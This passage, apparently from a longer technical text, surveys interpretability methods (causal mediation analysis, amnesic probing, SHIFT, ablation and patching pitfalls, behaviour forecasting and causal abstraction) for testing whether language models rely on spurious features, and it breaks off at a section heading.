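*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was the first large application of mediation analysis to language models. It examined gender bias, mainly in several sizes of GPT-2. In its example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The paper measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

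To measure an indirect effect, Vig et al. (2020) kept the word "nurse" in the prompt but gave one or more neurons the activations they have when the word is "man". They did this for 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. They also intervened on attention heads, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They gave the heads the attention weights they have when "she" is changed to "he", then compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming".

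Vig and colleagues conclude that gender bias in the small version of GPT-2 is concentrated in a small part of the network. Patching 10 of the model's 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and patching about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching all the neurons.

Many of the other 134 heads reduce the bias, so 10 heads can match the overall effect even though others also raise or lower the bias. The result shows that the 10 heads are sufficient to produce that effect, but it doesn't show that the bias would disappear if they stopped contributing.

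For the most important heads, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. In M4 they add up to twice the total, so these heads did not behave like M4's redundant cues. The effects of individual heads also approximately summed to the effect of patching all of them, differing by 0.7% to 11.3% across the versions of GPT-2.

The effects of individual neurons did not add up in this way. In the small version of GPT-2, they summed to 4.0, but the effect was 112.3 when Vig and colleagues patched all the neurons together. Vig and colleagues interpret this as synergy between neurons. Part of the gap could come from measuring effects as ratios. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, their separate effects of 0.6 sum to 6, but their joint effect is 1.6¹⁰ − 1, or about 109. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to the choice of measure.

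The overall pattern held for two other models that predict the next word, but only partly for models such as BERT that fill in missing words.

Researchers have since moved from neurons to the latents of sparse autoencoders, which are easier to interpret but more numerous. Running the network once for every latent would take too long, so they often use an approximation called attribution patching:

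NIE ≈ (gradient of y with respect to h, at h(x₀)) × (h(x₁) − h(x₀)).

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients give estimates for every latent at once. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that these estimates were accurate in most of the network but too low in some of the earliest layers, so they used a slower method based on Integrated Gradients, with ten points between the two values of the activation.

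By 2026, causal tests had become a normal part of this research. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss causal verification separately from circuit discovery. They still consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the critical failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Amnesic probing

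*Amnesic probing*, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, requires examples labelled with a property instead of the pairs of inputs used in patching. The researcher removes the property from the activations and measures how much worse the model performs. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats some of the original experiments with more precise ways of removing a property.

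Removing a property means removing the directions in the activations that distinguish its classes. If w is such a direction, written as a vector of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe to confirm that the activations contain the property.
2. Remove the property and check that a probe can no longer detect it.
3. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure its performance on its main task.
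4. Repeat the experiment with the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage, the first result is no evidence that the model used the property.

A further control adds the correct labels back to the altered activations. If performance doesn't recover, the removal must have destroyed something else.

The original study removed properties by *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this many times. *Mean projection* removes only one direction per class, the difference between the average activation for that class and the average for all the others. *LEACE* also uses the labels to find a small set of directions to remove, and it provably removes all linear information about the property.

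Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed three grammatical properties from BERT. Before any removal, the model output words that were visible in the text with 94.1% accuracy. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, with the result for removing random directions in brackets.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
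| Detailed part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Basic part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 779 directions, while mean projection removed 41. BERT base represents each word with only 768 numbers, so removing that many random directions destroys almost all the information in the representation. In the original study, removing the property did more damage than the random control in all three cases, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed more projections to remove it.

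With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions, which had almost no effect. This supports the original claim that BERT uses grammatical information. However, removing the basic part of speech lowered accuracy by only 7 points with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, compared with about 32 in the 2021 experiments. This suggests that BERT depends on grammatical information much less than those experiments implied.

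The size of the effect depends on the removal method. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 14.6 points with mean projection and by 7.3 with LEACE, although a probe for those relations had the same accuracy after both. Neither method is designed to remove information that only a nonlinear probe could detect.

The control that restores the labels is less convincing. It required a change to the model that left accuracy below 6% before the labels were added back. With the labels, accuracy rose to between 96% and 97% for mean projection and LEACE, above the unmodified model's 94.1%. A part-of-speech label can't identify a particular word, so something else in the setup must have contributed to the recovery.

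Amnesic probing also fails when the spurious feature, Z, perfectly matches the core feature, X. In the toy data, they match, so the direction that mean projection finds for Z also encodes X. Removing that direction makes all five models output 0 on every input, and their accuracy falls to 50%, as if they all relied on Z.

If the two cues vary independently, mean projection removes only h₂ from M3 and M4. M3's accuracy stays at 100%, while M4's rises from 75% to 100% because all its errors came from the side cue. M4 therefore used the cue, but someone looking only for a drop in accuracy would conclude that it didn't.

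### SHIFT: removing unintended features by hand

Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT to correct a classifier when an unintended feature always matches the label in the available data. A person inspects the internal features that the classifier uses and removes the ones that seem irrelevant to the task.

They tested it on biographies of professors and nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Marks and colleagues built classifiers from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, by training a linear classifier on each model's activations. They then applied SHIFT in four steps:

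1. **Finding the features.** They estimated how setting each sparse autoencoder latent to zero would affect the classifier's loss, which measures its error. They kept the latents with the largest effects, 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
2. **Judging them.** They read the texts in which each latent was most active and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant to profession. One, for example, promoted language associated with women in biographies of women.
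3. **Removing them.** They set these latents to zero whenever the model ran.
4. **Retraining.** They trained the linear classifier again on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses, using the altered activations.

The next table gives the results on the test data. "Profession" is the share of biographies that the classifier assigned to the correct profession. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on this measure. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

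| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Removing random latents | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| **SHIFT** | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
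| **SHIFT with retraining** | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Removing neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Removing latents chosen with test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The concept bottleneck is an earlier method in which a classifier is given only how closely the activations match a set of concepts. The three methods at the bottom use labelled data that separate profession from gender, which SHIFT doesn't have.

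The original classifiers mostly followed gender. Judging by its scores, the Pythia classifier gave the correct profession only about 24% of the time when gender and profession pointed to different answers. This rose to about 85% with SHIFT and 91% after retraining. For Gemma, the figures are 36%, 75% and 93%.

The retraining result is the strongest evidence that SHIFT worked. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the retraining data, so the classifier could have learned the same shortcut again. But its predictions matched gender only close to 50% of the time, and its accuracy nearly equalled that of a classifier trained on balanced data. For Gemma, retraining was essential, because SHIFT alone did worse than the concept bottleneck.

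The experiment is less informative about how well people can recognise unintended features. The judges were the researchers, who had designed the data and knew that gender was the feature to remove. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that works even when nobody knows the unintended signal in advance, but testing this would require judges who didn't know the signal.

They also argue that their choice of latents was nearly optimal, because it performed about as well as a choice based on the test labels. But they removed 43 of the 46 Gemma latents, and any two choices of 43 from 46 share at least 40. For Pythia, any two choices of 55 from 67 share at least 43. The random control doesn't address this overlap, because it drew from all the latents in the autoencoders, most of which probably had little effect on the classifier. A better control would remove 43 or 55 latents at random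 from those found in the first step and then retrain.

The first step can also miss features that matter. If M4 were the classifier, setting h₂ to zero on (1, 1) would leave the output unchanged, so a human judge might never see the side cue. Real classifiers have graded outputs, so removing a redundant cue can still change the loss slightly, which makes the cue easier to detect. A latent that is never active in the biographies used for the search will show no effect, even if it would strongly affect the classifier's answer on other inputs.

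## When interventions mislead and correlations predict better

An intervention inside a network is usually better evidence of reliance than a probe, but it can still mislead. An ablation may barely change the output even though the model uses the component, and a patch may change the output through a pathway that the model otherwise never uses. Some patterns that don't cause a behaviour still predict it well.

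### Components that compensate for an ablation

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They measured each layer's importance by the score the model gives its most likely next word. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to this score. The *total effect* is how far the score falls when the layer is removed and the later layers respond.

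Removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it, so McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and the late layers that normally lower the leading word's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that adds 10 points would seem to add only 3.

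In the extreme case, a backup does nothing while the main component works, but replaces it completely when it fails. Ablating the main component then has no effect, even though that component produces the whole output in every ordinary run. In M4, both cues are always active, but removing one component gives the same result in both cases.

Small ablation effects are common for attention heads too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to what followed it. Removing the five strongest reduced a model's ability to continue repeated sequences by between 3.6% (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads reduced this ability by 97.1%, while removing 443 heads outside the group reduced it by 2.9%. These figures don't show whether the remaining heads in the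 group changed their behaviour after the five strongest were removed or had already been performing the same function.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and in each model they found one or two "core" neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the activation of these neurons in steps. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and m the midpoint between them. A dose λ sets the activation to

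m − λ(a′ − a)/2.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the activation for the opposite statement. For doses between 1 and −1, the contribution E of many later neurons to the correct verdict followed roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ.

A neuron with a negative slope γ is a *counterweight*. It opposes the core neurons in ordinary use, but less so as their signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 later neurons and directions, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. On this account, ablating the core neurons reduces opposition that was already present.

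The evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose neurons that promote or suppress words about truth rather than a random sample. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one by one, the heads that suppress copying lost almost all of their strength and the net contribution of the backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response. A compensating effect that passes through intermediate components could still produce that response, but suppression that lifts in direct reaction to the missing signal could not.

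Whichever explanation is right, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a model ignores a side cue. The tester should also measure the component's direct effect, and ablate the component together with its likely backups.

### Activations the network never produces

An ablation can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. On a scale where the true statement is at 1 and the false one is at −1, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2. This reverses and exaggerates the signal the experimenter wanted to remove. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset is closer to neutral overall, but if the neuron's activations on the two statements are nearly equal, even a small distance from their midpoint is a large dose.

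More refined methods have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tests patching along the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and searching for a direction that controls the output. It compares activations using the Earth Mover's Distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

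That can make the results of such experiments depend on details that never matter in ordinary use, although the altered networks often behave as intended and the conclusions can still be right. For example, suppose one version of M4 outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is at least 0.4, and another does so if the sum is at least 0.6. Both compute "X or Z" on every real input, because h₁ and h₂ are always 0 or 1. If a tester replaces h₂ with its average, 0.5, on the input X = 0, Z = 1, the version with the lower threshold still outputs 1, so the side cue seems unnecessary, but the other version switches to 0. Patching in 0, a value h₂ takes on other inputs, changes both outputs to 0.

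### Patches that open an idle pathway

Experimenters often patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component, because a network may spread one feature over many neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, describes how this can go wrong. A small network that copies its input x has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

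0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The input affects the output only through h₃. The unit h₁ follows the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the network runs on x = 1, and an experimenter patches in the value from a run on x = 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds 2 to each unit. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The output changes only because the patch uses the difference in h₁, a disconnected unit, to change h₂, an idle one. Since the network also outputs 5 when x = 5, the patch can wrongly appear to have found where the network stores its input.

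The same patch could make M3 appear to rely on the side cue, which it stores in h₂ but doesn't use. If we add a third activation h₃ that is always 0 and make the output h₁ + 2h₃, M3 still computes X. But patching from X = 0, Z = 1 into X = 0, Z = 0 along the direction halfway between h₂ and h₃ changes the output from 0 to 1. Editing the input shows that this is misleading. Changing Z alone never changes M3's output, so h₂ has no effect to mediate.

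Makelov and colleagues report real cases in GPT-2. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to" with "Mary". They searched for directions that control the output and found one that seemed to encode the order of the names, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found such directions for factual recall, and showed that patching one is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the network's weights. This could explain why researchers can change a fact the model recalls by editing layers that don't seem to store it. The same kind of search also found a direction for name order in the main stream of activations between layers, and this one passed further tests of its role.

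Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The test for an illusion splits a direction into a part that affects the output of the next weights and a part that doesn't, patches only the part that does, and checks whether most of the effect disappears. Wu and colleagues apply this test to h₃, the unit that the copying network actually uses. The part of h₃'s direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test wrongly classifies h₃ as an illusion.

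The 20% figure holds only without a step in the original code, which first stretches the remaining vector to length 1. In this network, that step removes the loss, because the activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the loss even larger. But the stretched vector is the same for the misleading diagonal, so the diagonal passes the test too. Without stretching, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than the real pathway does. The test doesn't distinguish the two here with or without stretching, so Wu and colleagues' main criticism of it holds.

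Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. In the layers at issue, the patches changed the answer as intended at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much a patch narrowed the gap between the two names' scores, and a patch can narrow it substantially without changing the answer. This objection weakens the name-order example, but the arithmetic of the copying network is not in dispute. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about a network's geometry that are worth discovering. That view is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a network could do, but a test for spurious features concerns what it does on inputs people might give it. On those inputs, h₂ in the copying network never changes.

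### Removing too little information

Amnesic probing by INLP removed so many directions from BERT's activations for a task with 41 grammatical classes that it destroyed almost all the information in them. It can also remove too little when there are few classes.

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether a sentence still follows after one phrase replaces another. "She owns a poodle" implies "She owns a dog", but "She owns no poodle" doesn't imply "She owns no dog". The correct label is known to depend only on the relation between the two phrases and on whether the context preserves or reverses it. They used INLP's repeated linear probes to remove each property from the last activations before the classifier. The table gives the results for a RoBERTa model that was right 79.8% of the time before any removal.

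| Property removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in task accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.1 |
| Type of context | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.1 |
| Both together | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.3 |
| The correct label itself | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.6 |

The usual logic would imply that the model uses none of these, not even the answer. Removing the label lowered accuracy more in a second RoBERTa model, by 16.5 points, but removing either property alone still had no effect.

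Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the method deleted too few directions from a large and redundant representation. They discount nonlinear information because, they write, the model's final layer is linear. This explanation can't be complete, because a linear classifier that still scores 78% after the removal would itself be a linear probe for the label, and a far better one than those that had just failed. Either the part of the model after the deletion is nonlinear, as RoBERTa's standard classifier is, or the probing stopped before it had found all the linear information about the label.

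The same paper introduces *mnestic probing*, which keeps only the directions that the probes found. As Rozanova and colleagues added these directions one by one, accuracy rose steeply with the directions for the label, the two properties together and the relation between the phrases. With those for the type of context, it rose barely faster than with random directions. Random directions were an erratic control, because as few as three sometimes restored the original accuracy. Keeping a direction also keeps everything correlated with it. Mnestic probing can therefore show that a small set of directions is sufficient for the task, but if X and Z always match, it attributes the core cue's effect to the side cue.

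### Averages over a dataset

As with edits to the input, an average can hide how an intervention inside the network changes the results on individual inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes two cases of this. In one, a sparse autoencoder latent seemed important for the task with Mary and John when its effect was averaged over all the sentences, but it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave".

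The other case concerned a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. On a set of questions about gun rights, stronger steering smoothly raised the average probability of the intended answer, but the probability fell on a substantial share of the questions. The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean.

Variance helps only if the sample contains inputs where the component matters. In M5, deleting the activation that stores the marker changes the output only when R is 1 and the cues conflict. That happens on one input in two million, so a sample of a thousand will almost certainly show a mean and variance of zero.

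### Forecasting the rule from attention patterns

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, set interventions aside at first and tried to predict how models would behave on a new kind of input by observing them on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data:

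- *Equal count*: the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- *Nested*: in addition, no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before it.

Every true string in the training data satisfied both the equal-count rule and the nested rule, and every false string satisfied neither. The test strings, such as "())(()", had equal counts but incorrect nesting, so a model that labelled them false was following the nested rule. The models had one to three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer, and differed in random seed and in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

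The models disagreed widely on the test strings. Sixty-six labelled every string true, consistent with the equal-count rule, while 10.4% labelled at least nine in ten false. Eighteen one-layer models labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. Like M5, these models have a second rule that appears only on another kind of input.

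The researchers then looked at where each head attended when the model reached the end of a familiar string. They call a position a *violation* if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(()", only the third bracket is a violation. Some heads reliably separated violations from other positions, and nearly all of these were of two types. A *violation-detecting* head always attends to the violations. A *sign-matching* head attends to the violations if the last bracket is one, and to the other positions if it isn't. In the example, the last bracket isn't a violation, so a sign-matching head attends to everything except the third bracket. Sign-matching heads were far more common, appearing in about nine in ten of the models that had either type.

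A model with such a head usually followed the nested rule on the test strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled more than half the test strings false, and 68% of all the models that did so had the head. The next table compares the head with two other ways of picking out the nested models. The scores are AUCs for models not used to fit the predictors, and the last column is for models whose combination of depth and weight decay was also new.

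| Basis of the forecast | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of either type of head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings alone gave the best forecast when the predictor had seen models with the same settings. For new settings, forecasts based on the settings alone were close to chance, while those based on attention patterns kept much of their accuracy.

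Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads caused the behaviour by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, which erased the attention patterns. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nested rule less often, as expected if those heads implement it, but models with sign-matching heads followed it *more* often. The presence of a sign-matching head therefore predicted the nested rule even though its attention pattern made the model less likely to follow that rule. The researchers got the same result when they ablated one head at a time or used average attention patterns.

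This reversal, the headline result, depends on how the heads are sorted. Li and colleagues found it when they sorted the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as in the forecasts, ablating either type tended to weaken the nested rule. The difference may arise because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to attending to violations on the test strings. So some heads associated with the nested rule do suppress it, but the heads used in the forecasts mostly seem to support it.

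A pattern can predict a rule without implementing it if both have a common cause. For example, a bright night predicts a large tide because the moon contributes to both. Here the common cause would be the training run, which leads some networks to represent nesting and leaves traces of this in several places. Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads are either by-products of learning the rule or parts that malfunction on the new strings.

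The effects of ablation on familiar strings were a poor guide to its effects on the test strings. Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average but often had a large effect on the test strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. It may be low partly because the effects on familiar strings varied so little, which tends to weaken any correlation. Even so, a tester who ablated a component on familiar data would often have concluded that it hardly mattered.

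### A second setting with 79 models

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. These were always the same word in training, but in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's is "does".

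In 59 of the models, a head in the first three layers reliably attended to the main auxiliary just before the question began. The published scores imply that about 45 of these 59 models moved the main auxiliary on the new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head. The presence of such a head is therefore a useful predictor, though much less reliable than the one for brackets. Although these heads helped predict which models would use the main-clause rule, ablating them changed the models' use of it by less than one percentage point on average and did not change accuracy on familiar sentences.

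The familiar sentences are not enough to justify calling these heads "Main Auxiliary-Detecting". The main auxiliary always came first in those sentences, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would look the same. The same ambiguity arises with M1 and M2, and only the new sentences resolve it.

### Forecasting which answers are correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers on five tasks were correct after the prompts changed in ways that shouldn't matter. One task is to decide whether an item's price lies between two limits, and the changed prompts use a different currency.

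Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from an algorithm that the model seems to use on familiar prompts and from the activations that stand for its key variable, such as whether the price is within the limits. It then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the activations for the key variable.
2. Patch them into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
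3. Check how often the outputs match what the algorithm would give with that value.

If the saved value works in many other contexts, the model has probably computed it properly, and the method predicts a correct answer. The table gives AUCs for five of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tested. For the confidence scores and the simulation, it shows the best version of each that they tried.

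| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on the last word of the prompt | Probe on the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | **0.856** |
| Name completion, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | **0.997** |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | **0.931** |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | **0.810** |
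| Following an instruction, longer prompt | **0.931** | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was best for eight of the ten changes. Its lead was much less consistent on familiar prompts, where, for example, an ordinary probe beat it 0.955 to 0.907 on the price task.

In these totals, counterfactual simulation has the advantage of using causal features, but also of rerunning the model many times, which a probe doesn't do. Comparing the two probes isolates the effect of the features. The probe on the causal variable was clearly better for six of the ten changes and about equal for the other four, including both changes to the exam questions. Causal features seem to hold up better, although some of the simulation's success probably comes from rerunning the model.

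Some early-layer activations had a large causal effect, passing the patching test almost perfectly, but predicted poorly whether the model's answer was right. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model computing these early values easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.

### What separates the two designs

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they make different predictions from different information. Li and colleagues compare many models and predict which rule each will follow on a new kind of input, using only that model's behaviour on familiar inputs. A feature can help with this if it tends to develop in the same training runs as the rule. Huang and colleagues compare many answers from a single model, using its activations on the new input itself. A feature helps there if its value goes wrong when the answer does, so a step in the computation that produces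 the answer is a natural place to look.

Li and colleagues' method is meant for choosing between models before using them, while Huang and colleagues' method suits deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Neither directly tests reliance on a spurious feature. If a model had learned M2's rule, counterfactual simulation built around that rule could confirm that the model applied it consistently, even though the model got every conflicting input wrong. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing algorithms that solve the task correctly, which requires knowing the intended rule.

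Each method also has requirements that may be hard to meet. Large language models aren't available in sets of 270 comparable copies. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that single heads may matter less in larger networks. Counterfactual simulation needs at least a partial algorithm for the task, and it did worse than the model's own confidence on familiar exam questions, which share little except their multiple-choice format.

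### Prediction as the goal

Li and colleagues draw an instrumentalist conclusion from their results. *Instrumentalists* hold that science should predict what we can observe, and that a theory can succeed even if its hidden entities are not real, whereas *realists* hold that a good theory describes things that exist. If thinking of a network as representing nested structure lets us predict its behaviour, Li and colleagues see no need to show that a particular head implements the nesting. They point out that geneticists also learn from correlations, such as one between red hair and tolerance to painkillers, and that even precise gene editing can disturb unrelated processes.

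According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others take the related position that researchers should judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on well-chosen practical tasks, called proxies, rather than by whether they recover the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which worked on their training distribution but failed on others.

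Li and colleagues' own results support this reply. Depth, width and weight decay gave the best forecasts of all, but their score fell from 0.95 to 0.54 when the models came from new settings. There was no way to tell from the first score that this would happen. Forecasts from attention patterns declined less, but only testing them in the new settings could show that. The reply applies as much to interventions as to correlations, because causal evidence also needs assumptions to transfer, as the correlation of 0.24 between ablation effects shows.

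The instrumentalists are still right that a forecast can be useful before anyone understands why it works, but checking a forecast requires cases where the outcome is known. Li and colleagues could score theirs because they knew which strings separate the two rules and could test every model on a thousand of them. For M5, the corresponding test set would consist of inputs with the marker, and a tester who has never thought of the marker has no reason to build that set.

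## Structural evidence from matching the model to an algorithm

Counterfactual simulation, the method that worked best for Huang and colleagues, starts from an algorithm that the model seems to follow. Evidence that a model follows one algorithm and not another is *structural*, meaning that it shows which variables the model computes and how they depend on one another. Such evidence would be a powerful way to rule out reliance on spurious features. If it shows that a model computes its answer from the core cue through known steps, none of which use the side cue, it excludes at once every rule that uses the side cue. The evidence can do this only if no rival algorithm fits it equally well.

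### Circuits and causal abstraction

A *circuit* is a part of the network that reproduces a given behaviour when the rest is removed. It consists of components and connections, with at least one path from input to output. In M3, the path from X through h₁ to the output is a circuit, because removing h₂ changes nothing. A circuit shows where a computation happens but not what the computation is.

*Causal abstraction* relates a network to a simpler algorithm. The algorithm is a structural causal model with a few variables. It is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network have matching effects. Let τ be a function that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. For every input x and every intervention, the requirement is

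τ(network run on x with h ← v) = algorithm run on τ(x) with V ← τ(v).

The translation depends on an alignment, which assigns a separate block of the network to each variable in the algorithm. The definition in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also has a leftover block for parts of the network that stand for nothing in the algorithm. For M3 and the algorithm "output X", h₁ stands for X and h₂ goes into the leftover block.

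### One interchange, step by step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* using the *hierarchical equality task*, which psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four items w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is true if both pairs match (w = x and y = z) or if neither does. An obvious algorithm computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results.

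An *interchange intervention* runs the network on a base input but gives one part of it the activations from a source input. This is activation patching with one addition, which is that the algorithm predicts the result of every swap. Suppose the base is (a, a, b, c), the source is (d, e, f, f), and the experimenter swaps the variable for the left pair:

| Run of the algorithm | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Output |
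|---|---|---|---|
| Base (a, a, b, c) | yes | no | false |
| Source (d, e, f, f) | no | yes | false |
| Base, with the left variable from the source | no | no | **true** |

The experimenter then takes the activations that supposedly represent the left pair from the network's run on the source, patches them into its run on the base, and checks whether the output is "true".

Both ordinary runs output "false", so a network that outputs "true" after the swap cannot simply have copied the source's answer. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Guessing between two equally common answers gives 50%.

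A rival algorithm might store only the first item, w, and do everything else in one later step. It also predicts "true" for this swap, because d doesn't match a. The source (d, d, f, f) separates the two algorithms. Its left pair matches, as the base's does, so the original algorithm predicts that the output stays "false". The rival predicts "true", because replacing a with d breaks the match. If the output stays "false", this swap shows that these activations don't store the first item. Other activations still might, so to rule out the rival entirely, the experimenter has to search the network for any place where it would fit.

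### Distributed alignment search

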